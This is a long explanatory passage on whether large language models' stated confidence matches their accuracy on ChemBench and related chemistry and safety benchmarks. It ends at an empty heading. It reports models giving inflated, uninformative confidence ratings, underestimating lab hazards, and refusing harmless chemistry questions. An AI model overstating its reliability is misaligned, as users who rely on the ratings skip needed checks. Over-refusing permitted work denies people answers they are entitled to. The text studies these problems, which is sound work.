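Mirza and colleagues asked some of the best-performing models on ChemBench to rate their confidence, and for several of them the ratings had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. Claude-3.5 Sonnet's ratings tracked correctness better on average. Later studies of other models, mostly on questions outside chemistry, found that confidence often rises with accuracy but tends to be too high, especially on hard questions.

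### Rating a question before answering it

The confidence prompt gave the model a ChemBench question, along with the options if it was multiple choice, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 its confidence that it would answer correctly. The prompt did not include an answer, so the rating was a forecast.

Rating a finished answer is a different task from predicting whether you will get a question right. Before working out how many proton NMR signals 2-butanol gives, a model can only estimate how well it does on questions of this kind. Once it has an answer and the steps that led there, it can check whether it wrongly treated the two CH2 hydrogens as equivalent. If its answer isn't among the options, it also has good reason to lower its rating. The ChemBench ratings may therefore understate how well the same models would have judged finished answers.

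Seeing an answer doesn't guarantee that a model will rate its confidence better, though. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and the models tended to be too confident that the answers were correct.

A laboratory could use forecasts to decide, before paying for any answers, which questions to give to a cheap model and which to send straight to a chemist. A chemist who already has an answer would find a rating of that answer more useful, but ChemBench did not test such ratings.

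### Why the team asked in words

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step they calculate a probability for every possible next token. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability it assigns to "B" is a natural measure of its confidence in option B.

Mirza and colleagues asked for a rating instead, partly because many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. Asking for a rating is also closer to how chemists use chatbots, since they can ask one how sure it is but can't inspect its internal numbers. Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when a system uses tools. In PaperQA2, for example, the probability of the next word in the reply is a poor indicator of whether the search found the right papers.

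The team also wanted to measure confidence in the meaning of an answer. A token probability applies to one specific wording, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might split its probability among "3", "three" and "There are three signals", so each looks unlikely even though they all mean the same thing. A confidence rating can, in principle, apply to the answer itself.

But a confidence rating is generated text too, and it may reflect habits of phrasing more than any estimate of whether the answer is right. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91 percent of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5 percent, much like the round numbers people give.

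Token probabilities would probably not have been a clear improvement on stated confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined them in open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question, so the probabilities no longer separated reliable answers from doubtful ones. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, often slightly better. They warn that the comparison is imperfect, because if a model writes out its reasoning and concludes that the answer is C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was.

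### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

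Here *N* is the total number of answers, *M* is the number of groups and *n* is the number of answers in a group. "Acc" is the share of a group's answers that are right, and "conf" is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) subtracts confidence from accuracy, so both have to be on the same scale. If a model is right 70 percent of the time when it rates its confidence as 4, someone would first have to decide what percentage a 4 stands for, and the ECE would depend on that decision.

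Discrimination doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC, the measure that Choung and colleagues used for their preference network, is the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

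Some models state full confidence in almost every answer, so many of their ratings are tied. To expose this, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of AUROC that gives no credit for ties. A model that rates every answer 5 scores 0.5 on AUROC, the same as random ratings, but 0 on the strict version.

The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. Both models use only two confidence levels, each for 50 questions.

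| | Right at the lower level | Right at the higher level | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 50, at 80% confidence | 45 of 50, at 100% confidence | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 20 of 50, at 40% confidence | 30 of 50, at 60% confidence | 0 | 0.60 |

Model A's confidence is far too high, averaging 90 percent when only half its answers are right, but it separates right answers from wrong ones very well. A chemist who checked only the answers given with 80 percent confidence would catch 45 of the 50 mistakes. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but checking the less confident half of its answers would catch only 30 mistakes, five more than checking 50 answers at random.

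Model A's miscalibration is also easy to correct. Changing its "100 percent" ratings to 90 and its "80 percent" ratings to 10, to match how often it was right, would reduce the ECE to 0 without changing the order of the ratings. Adjusting Model B's ratings in this way would not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they don't contain the information needed to do so.

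If Model A had used ratings of 5 and 4 instead of percentages, its AUROC would still be 0.90, but its ECE would be undefined. With a 1-to-5 scale, it is therefore much easier to tell whether a model's ratings are informative than whether they are too high.

### What the ratings on ChemBench showed

Mirza and colleagues plotted how often each model was right at each confidence rating and how often it gave that rating. Their standard for calibration was loose, requiring only that accuracy rise with the rating, but they still judged most of the models they tested to be poorly calibrated and their ratings misleading.

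Claude-3.5 Sonnet looked better calibrated on average, but its ratings were still misleading on some groups of questions, such as those about hazard pictograms. This may be because its ratings followed the topic more than the individual question. ChemBench mixes topics on which models do well with others on which they do badly. A model that gave 4 to every general chemistry question and 2 to every question about hazard labels would be right more often overall when its rating was higher, even if its ratings were useless within each topic. Such ratings would be of little use to a chemist who works in one area.

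The team's standard is lenient enough that both Model A and Model B would pass it, but it can be harsh on a model that rarely uses one of the ratings. If a model gives a rating of 1 only ten times, a single lucky guess raises the share of right answers at that rating by 10 points, and the line may dip between 1 and 2 by chance. AUROC is less sensitive to this because it compares every right answer with every wrong one, so a rarely used rating has little influence. It would also have quantified the difference between Claude-3.5 Sonnet and the other models.

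### Overconfident or uninformative?

The ratings support the criticism that some models' stated confidence was uninformative about whether their answers were right. They give less direct support to the claim in the ChemBench paper's abstract that the models "provide overconfident predictions".

A model's confidence ratings can be uninformative without being overconfident. If a model rates every question 2 and gets 60 percent right, its ratings don't help anyone find the mistakes, but they aren't too high. Claude-3.5 Sonnet's ratings on the pictogram questions were like this, averaging about 2 whether it was right or wrong.

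Judging whether a model is overconfident requires knowing what accuracy each rating stands for. Suppose a model is right on 70 percent of the questions that it rates 4. If the five ratings stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the model is overconfident by 5 points. If they stand for 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, it is overconfident by 10. But if a 4 just means "probably", it isn't overconfident. Mirza and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with the rating. That test doesn't depend on which of these readings is right, so it can't detect overconfidence.

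A model that gave its top confidence rating to most questions and got half of them wrong would clearly be overconfident. The paper reports that GPT-4 gave high ratings to some wrong answers on safety questions, which also suggests overconfidence. For the models as a group, though, it is safer to call the ratings uninformative than overconfident.

Müller and colleagues point out that the standard methods for correcting confidence scores assume that the scores still have some relation to correctness. If that relation is missing, adjusting the scores can't restore it.

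### The same scale in water engineering

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) also used a 1-to-5 scale and reported more of the numbers in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They built Hydro-SE Bench, a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on subjects such as hydrology, dams and industry standards, and collected confidence ratings from two models, GLM-4-32B and the larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

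Their prompt, unlike ChemBench's, included the answer the model had already chosen. It told the model to act as an expert evaluator and give a confidence score for "this answer", without saying whose answer it was.

GLM-4-32B rated its confidence 5 out of 5 on 81.4 percent of the questions and got 74.4 percent of those right. When it gave a 4, it was right only 34.8 percent of the time, which is overconfident on almost any reading of the scale.

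The ratings were still somewhat informative. GLM-4-32B got 68 percent of all the questions right, which implies that about 89 percent of its right answers received a 5, compared with about 65 percent of its wrong ones. Treating all ratings below 5 as equal gives an AUROC of about 0.62, close to Model B's. An engineer who checked only the answers rated below 5 would check fewer than one in five but miss about two-thirds of the mistakes.

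DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's confidence tracked its accuracy better. Its accuracy rose steadily as its confidence rating went from 3 to 5, and the ratings averaged 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones. But it gave the top rating of 5 on 71 percent of the questions, so the ratings could not distinguish among most of its answers.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would meet the ChemBench standard, at least over the confidence range it mostly used. The two benchmarks differ in subject, language and models, and Hydro-SE Bench had the advantage of showing the answer, so the better result can't be attributed to newer models alone.

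### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Studies that ask for confidence as a percentage can measure overconfidence directly, by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models and six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, and their average accuracy was 79 percent.

Difficulty had a large effect that this average does not show. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 59 percent correct. All but the smallest model were underconfident on easy science trivia and reading comprehension.

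Different kinds of questions vary in more than difficulty, so the team also built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the researchers could check the model's confidence against it. For a margin of 1 year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2 percent, while the real probability was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 percent and 92.0 percent.

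Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. If a person's accuracy falls from 95 percent on an easy test to 30 percent on a hard one, while their confidence falls only from 85 to 60 percent, they will look underconfident on the easy test and badly overconfident on the hard one.

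ChemBench-Mini leans toward advanced questions, and strict marking lowers accuracy further, so a model whose confidence changes little with difficulty would probably look overconfident on it. The same model might look underconfident on an introductory exam. A single overconfidence figure would therefore depend on the choice of questions as well as on the model.

LifeEval is a limited guide to chemistry because its questions state the margin allowed, which makes it obvious that guessing within a year is harder than guessing within 20. Hard NMR questions have no such obvious sign. For example, the three isomers of xylene look about equally difficult as SMILES strings, although one has twice as many NMR signals as another.

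### Does reasoning improve confidence?

Michael and colleagues classed five of the 11 models as reasoning models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models but by less than 2 in the reasoning models.

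The reasoning models were hardly any better at the task itself. Their guesses had an average 54.2 percent chance of falling within the margin, compared with 52.8 percent for the chat models and a possible maximum of 56.8 percent. So the improvement in confidence can't be a side effect of higher accuracy, as it could be on many other tests. Something other than reasoning could still explain it, since several of the chat models were small or older.

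In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions. The models often stated a confidence above 85 percent even when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on two older, easier tests, but much less so on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts.

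A model that always states the same high confidence will look well calibrated on an easy test, because it is usually right. Consistent with this, Mei and colleagues found that each model's calibration error fell as its accuracy rose. The relationship was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed better calibrated than the others on hard questions.

They also varied how much two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, reasoned before answering. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy and lowered calibration error. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy only slightly and calibration error much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This would make sense if reasoning helps with problems that can be worked out but can't supply a missing fact. ChemBench has questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall. Longer reasoning might therefore make a model's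 confidence more reliable when it predicts the number of NMR signals and less reliable when it gives the official hazard statements of an obscure compound, though none of these studies tested this.

Asking a model to review its reasoning also had mixed effects. In a second stage, Mei and colleagues gave the model a record of its first attempt and asked for a new confidence figure, sometimes telling it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So it probably matters whether a model is forecasting its success or rating finished work, but which is better calibrated may depend on the model.

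Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models without reasoning, across seven question sets, most of them scientific. Reasoning models' confidence tracked accuracy slightly better, most noticeably for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the hardest sets. The models in the study had at most 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their size may explain part of the disagreement with Michael and colleagues, who found a strong positive relation overall.

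### Accurate models with poor confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 commercial models using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100 percent gives 0.30. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score doesn't depend on how a researcher groups the answers. It depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so it doesn't isolate any of the three.

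ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the team keeps private to keep them out of training data. Some require exact arithmetic or picturing how objects move. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. There is no chemistry category. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25 percent confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

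Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser, even though all five were right more than half the time. Accuracy didn't predict the ranking well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69 percent right, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, which was much worse than the scores of both models from the previous generation.

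The study also ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at the lowest level to 0.117 at the standard level, and was about the same (0.121) at the highest. This fits Mei and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helps up to a point.

### Newer models on chemistry questions

The newer ChemBench scores, from the leaderboard and later papers, cover accuracy but not confidence. The confidence ratings in the ChemBench paper are for models from 2024 or earlier. The closest evidence for more recent models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 12 of them on chemistry questions from another benchmark, SciKnowEval.

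These questions have four options. In one example, the model had to pick the molecule that was the right starting material for a product written as a SMILES string. The model had to reason step by step, choose an answer and then state its confidence in that answer as a number from 0 to 1.

The table shows seven of the models. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

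| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 | 0.173 | 0.232 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
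| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100.0% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.246 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated. It also beat the constant forecast, as did the two GPT models, which is only possible if a model's confidence is higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-5.2's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.106, so it must have been too confident at some confidence levels and not confident enough at others.

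DeepSeek-V3.1 stated 100 percent confidence for practically every answer but got more than four in ten wrong. Its confidence was far too high and did not indicate which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings were nearly as uniform. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are harder to judge, since their ratings may have been fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones but lost that advantage by being too high.

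Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that greater ability doesn't eliminate overconfidence. That fits most of the 12 models, but the three exceptions show that a general-purpose model could be both accurate and well calibrated, at least on these questions. All 12 models are older than the Fable and GPT-6 models in the more recent chemistry tests.

A model can judge its confidence well on one test and poorly on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench but was badly overconfident in chemistry, while Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both. Differences between the prompts may explain some of this. The ConfidenceBench prompt defined 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options, while the chemistry prompt only requested a number. Mirza and colleagues used a third prompt format, so neither set of results can replace a new run on ChemBench.

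### Where the overconfidence may come from

Zhang and colleagues trace overconfidence to on-policy distillation, a method for improving models. In one version, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and is given both the question and the correct answer. The student is given only the question and is trained to write what the teacher would write. The teacher's certainty is justified because it has the answer, but the student learns to express the same certainty without it.

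To correct this, the team had the student answer each training question eight times and replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's answers that were right. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. After ordinary distillation on chemistry questions, its average confidence was 97 percent and its accuracy was 49 percent. With the new targets, its accuracy was about the same, at 50 percent, but its average confidence fell to 38 percent, which made it somewhat underconfident. Its discrimination also improved, as the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.39 to 0.60.

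The experiment shows that training can make stated confidence more informative without reducing accuracy. It doesn't establish why the commercial models are overconfident, because their makers don't disclose enough about their training. Michael and colleagues suggest human ratings as another possible cause. Companies adjust their models to suit these ratings, and if people prefer answers that sound sure, the models may learn to sound sure.

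### Asking the question again

Müller and colleagues also measured confidence by having each model answer every question ten times and taking the share of matching answers. If a question asks for the number of NMR signals and seven of the ten answers are "three", the confidence in "three" is 70 percent. Of their four methods for full-length answers, only this one was well calibrated across models and subjects, including on the hardest science questions.

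Comparing ten answers to the same question takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and someone has to decide which answers match. That is easy for a number or a letter but harder for a proposed synthesis. The method would be straightforward for most ChemBench questions, but the models could no longer be set to always choose the most probable next token, as the team had them do, because the ten answers would be nearly identical.

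Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Runcie and colleagues asked o3-mini each of their structure questions five times, and it got 29 percent of them wrong on every attempt. Wherever it gave the same wrong answer all five times, measuring confidence by repetition would have given that answer a score of 100 percent.

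## Was overconfidence worst on safety and toxicity questions?

The ChemBench results do not show that overconfidence was worst on safety and toxicity questions. Mirza and colleagues give two examples of misleading confidence, both from questions about chemical safety, but the main text of their paper does not rank topics by how well confidence matched accuracy. In one example, GPT-4 gave high ratings to six wrong answers. In the other, Claude-3.5 Sonnet gave low ratings to both right and wrong answers, which shows poor discrimination rather than overconfidence. Safety could still be among the worst topics, because the models got so many of these questions wrong.

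### What the questions ask

Toxicity and safety is ChemBench's second-largest topic, with 675 questions. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper, lists questions on GHS pictograms, hazard statements and daily allowed intakes among those the team generated from databases.

The GHS has nine pictograms, most of them a black symbol in a red diamond. A flame, for example, stands for substances that catch fire easily. A hazard statement is a standard sentence with a code, such as H225, "Highly flammable liquid and vapour". A daily allowed intake is the amount of a substance that a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk to health.

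Hazard statements make finer distinctions than pictograms. The common solvents acetone and diethyl ether both carry the flame pictogram, but acetone, which boils at 56 °C, is classed as "highly" flammable, while ether boils at about 35 °C, low enough to be classed as "extremely" flammable (H224). A model that had learned only that both liquids burn readily would choose the right pictogram but could still choose the wrong hazard statement.

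Mirza and colleagues also mention questions about the *safety profile* of compounds. A compound's safety profile is its overall set of hazards, such as whether it burns, irritates the eyes or does harm after repeated exposure.

### How a half-right label scores

Acetone's label carries two pictograms, the flame and the exclamation mark. The exclamation mark is there because acetone irritates the eyes and its vapor can cause drowsiness or dizziness.

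Suppose a question offers all nine pictograms and asks which belong on a bottle of acetone. The table compares ChemBench's marking with a more lenient measure called overlap. Overlap is the number of pictograms on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

| Model's answer | Correct decisions, out of 9 | ChemBench score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
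| Flame, exclamation mark | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Flame | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flame, exclamation mark, health hazard | 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Corrosion | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that lists only the flame symbol identifies acetone's most serious hazard, but it scores the same as an answer that lists only the corrosion symbol.

All-or-nothing marking can also make a model's confidence look too high. If a model is right about each of nine symbols 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all nine right only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). A confidence rating of 90 percent would then look far too high. The model may not have had the information to correct for this, since the confidence prompt, as Mirza and colleagues describe it, did not include the rule for marking half-right answers.

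The labelling rules make a perfect answer even harder. A label that carries the corrosion symbol for skin damage should not also carry the exclamation mark for skin irritation, because the stronger warning already covers it. A model gets the question wrong if it correctly infers that a corrosive liquid irritates the skin and adds the exclamation mark. Suppliers also sometimes classify the same chemical differently, so the expected answer can depend on the database used for the question.

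### GPT-4's seven answers

GPT-4 answered one of seven questions about safety profiles correctly. It rated its confidence at 1.0 for that answer and at 4.0, presumably an average, for the six wrong ones, so a user who relied on these ratings would have trusted the wrong answers over the correct one.

Seven answers, only one of them right, can't establish that GPT-4 was more confident in its worse answers, although they look like evidence of it. If the ratings had nothing to do with correctness, the right answer would still have the lowest rating one time in seven, or about 14 percent of the time, and more often if several answers tied for lowest.

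Mirza and colleagues don't explain how they chose this example. The example is compatible with uninformative ratings, because someone who looked through ten similar groups with such ratings would have a 79 percent chance of finding the same pattern at least once.

GPT-4's ratings are much better evidence of overconfidence, which doesn't depend on the one right answer. Suppose all six wrong answers had a rating of 4. If a 4 meant GPT-4 had an even chance of being right, it would get all six wrong only one time in 64. If a 4 meant a 75 percent chance, it would do so about one time in 4,000. These figures assume the questions were independent, and GPT-4 may well get questions about similar compounds wrong together. Even so, on any ordinary reading of the scale, the ratings were too high.

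But some of the six answers may have been partly right, and the seven questions are only about 1 percent of the safety topic. GPT-4's overconfidence on this group doesn't show how it did on the other 668 questions.

### Claude-3.5 Sonnet's low ratings

Claude-3.5 Sonnet's confidence ratings on questions about GHS pictograms averaged 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. Mirza and colleagues call these ratings misleading, although they were slightly higher for right answers.

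The difference is very small. Six answers would average 1.83 if five were rated 2 and one was rated 1. In that case, one point on one question would account for the whole gap. If every right answer were also rated 2, the AUROC would be 0.58, not much better than chance. The article does not give the number of pictogram questions, so the gap may come from more answers than this.

Either way, the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. If Claude-3.5 Sonnet got most of the pictogram questions wrong, a rating of about 2 was reasonable for the group as a whole. A user who saw that rating would have good reason to check every pictogram against the supplier's safety data sheet, but couldn't use it to decide which to check first.

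Someone relying on GPT-4's high ratings could skip a check that was badly needed, while someone relying on Claude-3.5 Sonnet's low ratings would do the check, even for answers that didn't need it.

### Why safety might still be among the worst topics

Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty, and models working without tools scored lowest on safety of any topic in the full ChemBench set. GPT-4o got 81 percent on general chemistry and 44 percent on safety. If it had stated 70 percent confidence on every question, it would have been underconfident by 11 points in general chemistry and overconfident by 26 points in safety.

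Real models may adjust their confidence to the topic, however, and Claude-3.5 Sonnet seems to have done so for pictograms. Overconfidence may also have been worst on another topic, such as the NMR questions, where even the best model was usually wrong and Jablonka found confident mistakes especially noticeable.

A single figure for safety could also hide large differences within the topic. A rating of 4 might be reasonable for questions from the German exam on dangerous chemicals, where the models did well, but far too high for questions about pictograms.

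### The German exam

The law behind the exam is Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Chemikalien-Verbotsverordnung*, 2017). It bans or restricts the sale of certain substances, mixtures and articles, and regulates how businesses may supply them.

In Germany, a business must get a permit or notify the authorities before selling certain dangerous chemicals, and either way it needs proof of expertise. According to Regierungspräsidium Tübingen's *Hinweise zur Sachkundeprüfung nach § 11 ChemVerbotsV* (2024), a regional authority's notes for exam candidates, people can provide this proof by passing an exam or by having equivalent training, such as a pharmacist's. The exam can be comprehensive or limited to biocides, to chemicals other than biocides, or to a specific substance.

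The exam certifies that someone knows enough to sell dangerous chemicals responsibly. It covers the properties and risks of the chemicals and the rules for supplying them, not laboratory skill or chemistry in general.

Candidates can study possible questions beforehand in a public question bank that the German states share. They can generally consult unannotated legal texts during the exam, but Regierungspräsidium Tübingen allows no other aids. Anyone who fails may retake the exam as often as necessary.

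On the questions the ChemBench team sampled from the bank, GPT-4 got 71 percent right, Claude-3.5 Sonnet got 61 percent, and the chemists got 3 percent. Mirza and colleagues conclude that the models would pass, but caution that the choice of questions affected the scores.

The two models' scores of 71 and 61 percent probably come from more than a handful of questions. If both models answered the same questions, and each answer was marked either right or wrong, there must have been at least 28 questions.

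Mirza and colleagues do not explain the chemists' 3 percent. It is too low to be ordinary guessing on questions with one right option, since guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time on average. Blank answers can't explain it either, because the website did not let the chemists skip questions.

The most likely explanation is unfamiliar material together with strict marking. If each question had five options, one or more of which could be right, there would be 31 possible answers, and a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time. The chemists scored about the same. That may be a coincidence, but with such strict marking, people who knew a fair amount about a question could still score almost nothing if they rarely got every option right.

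The material was probably unfamiliar because most of the chemists were doctoral students. They handle dangerous chemicals but have little reason to know which customers a shop may sell them to or what records it must keep. The study was also in English, so the chemists would have seen German legal terms in translation. A real candidate would normally have studied for the exam, but nothing suggests the volunteers had prepared for these questions.

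The question bank and the ordinance are both public, so they could easily have been in the models' training data. A model trained on the questions and their answers would do well even if it could not apply the rules to a new case.

These explanations are inferences, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. But they make it hard to treat the result as a comparison of how safely models and chemists would handle chemicals. For example, a chemist who doesn't know the rules for selling a solvent may still know to keep it away from a flame.

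### What refusals do to the scores

Commercial models are more likely to refuse safety questions than most others, because safety questions name toxic substances and concern their effects. An automatic filter may not distinguish well between a question about how to label a bottle and a request for help misusing its contents.

Refusals count as wrong answers, but they probably lower the safety scores only slightly. If a model refused 5 percent of the 675 safety questions, or about 34, and would have gotten half of those right, losing those 17 right answers would lower its safety score by 2.5 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap of more than 30 points between the safety and general chemistry scores.

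A refusal can also distort the confidence results. If a model rated its confidence on a question as 4 and then refused to answer, a simple count would include the refusal as a confident mistake, although the model had given no false information. A refusal is frustrating, but unlike a confident mistake, it leaves the user knowing that they still need an answer.

Mirza and colleagues hope to work with developers to run the leading models without the providers' filters. This would remove refusals that come from a separate filter, but not those that the model learned in training.

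Refusals were still unpredictable in 2026. *onepot-Bench 0* includes SynthRefusal, a test of how 13 models respond to questions about harmless and controlled molecules. Their behavior varied substantially with the type of molecule, the amount of reasoning, and how the question represented the molecule. A safety score may therefore depend partly on whether a question identifies a compound by its name or its SMILES string.

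### Accuracy on the same questions in 2025

Later tests of the safety questions measured only accuracy. The largest, in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used all 675 safety questions from the Jena ChemBench, not the lab's own dataset of the same name. It covered 18 models in 21 configurations, because some models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

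All the models scored below 50 percent, from 30.0 percent for the small Qwen-2.5-7B to 47.7 percent for Claude-3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, got 47.6 percent. GPT-4o got 43.7 percent, nearly the same as its score on the ChemBench leaderboard, so two separate sources agree, at least on this topic.

Size helped only a little. Among Meta's Llama-3.1 models, the score rose from 33.0 percent with 8 billion parameters to 40.1 percent with 405 billion. Reasoning had mixed effects:

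| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Claude-3.7 Sonnet | 47.7% | 45.8% |

With 675 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the small drop for Claude-3.7 Sonnet may be due to chance. The gains for the two Qwen models are larger. Reasoning may have helped them work out hazards from a compound's structure or rule out wrong answers.

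Shanghai AI Lab treats a higher score on these questions as a sign of greater risk, because knowledge of chemical hazards can help people who want to cause harm. Mirza and colleagues worry instead that a model with poor knowledge will mislead people who are trying to stay safe. A model that refuses dangerous requests and labels acetone correctly would address both concerns.

None of these runs recorded confidence, but every model in this group got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so high ratings on most of them would have been overconfident. S1-NexusAgent later scored much better with tools, which could justify higher ratings.

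### From choosing an answer to spotting a hazard

Working safely takes more than knowing what a pictogram means. Someone also has to notice a misplaced bottle, recognize why it is unsafe there and decide what to do. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps in models that could one day control laboratory robots.

A robot's head, torso and wrist cameras photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The tasks ranged from harmless ones to some so dangerous that the right response was to refuse. The standards came from US workplace safety rules and the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) for classifying and labelling chemicals.

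The models answered multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a second, open-ended test, they had to identify the unsafe factors and the resulting hazards, then write a plan of action. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 percent on the multiple-choice questions but only 53.7 out of 100 on the open-ended test. People with training in the field scored 92.0 and 87.3. Sun and colleagues report an average drop of 32 percent between the two tests across the models.

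Each model's multiple-choice score is the share of answers it got right, while its open score averages ten measures, including the overlap measure from the acetone example. A lower open score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model understood less. But the human score fell by less than 5 points, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain most of the models' drop. The people may have had an advantage, since they were trained annotators, and Sun and colleagues present their scores as an upper reference point.

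Models with equal multiple-choice scores could also differ on the open test. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both got 73.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o scored 41.7 on the open test and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.2.

GPT-5.2 lost many points for naming unsafe factors that the experts had not listed. It found about 70 percent of the factors on the experts' lists, but only 42 percent of the factors it named were on those lists. More worryingly, it underestimated the risk 32.9 percent of the time on tasks in the two highest risk levels, compared with 5.5 percent for the people. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lowest rates among the models, at 22.9 percent.

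Sun and colleagues did not ask for confidence ratings, so their study can't show whether models that underestimated a risk were also overconfident. The two errors are similar, but a model could rate a hazard too low and still report that it was unsure. A robot could then stop and ask for help.

Plans that looked good often differed from what an expert would do. GPT-4o, the judge, gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 out of 100 for whether they would work within the safety rules, but only half of them matched the experts' plans. People's plans averaged 88.4, and 85.4 percent of them matched. Some of the unmatched plans may have been acceptable, since there is often more than one safe way to do a task. Still, a reader with no more expertise than the judge could easily have accepted a plan that an expert would have rejected.

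### Who could be harmed

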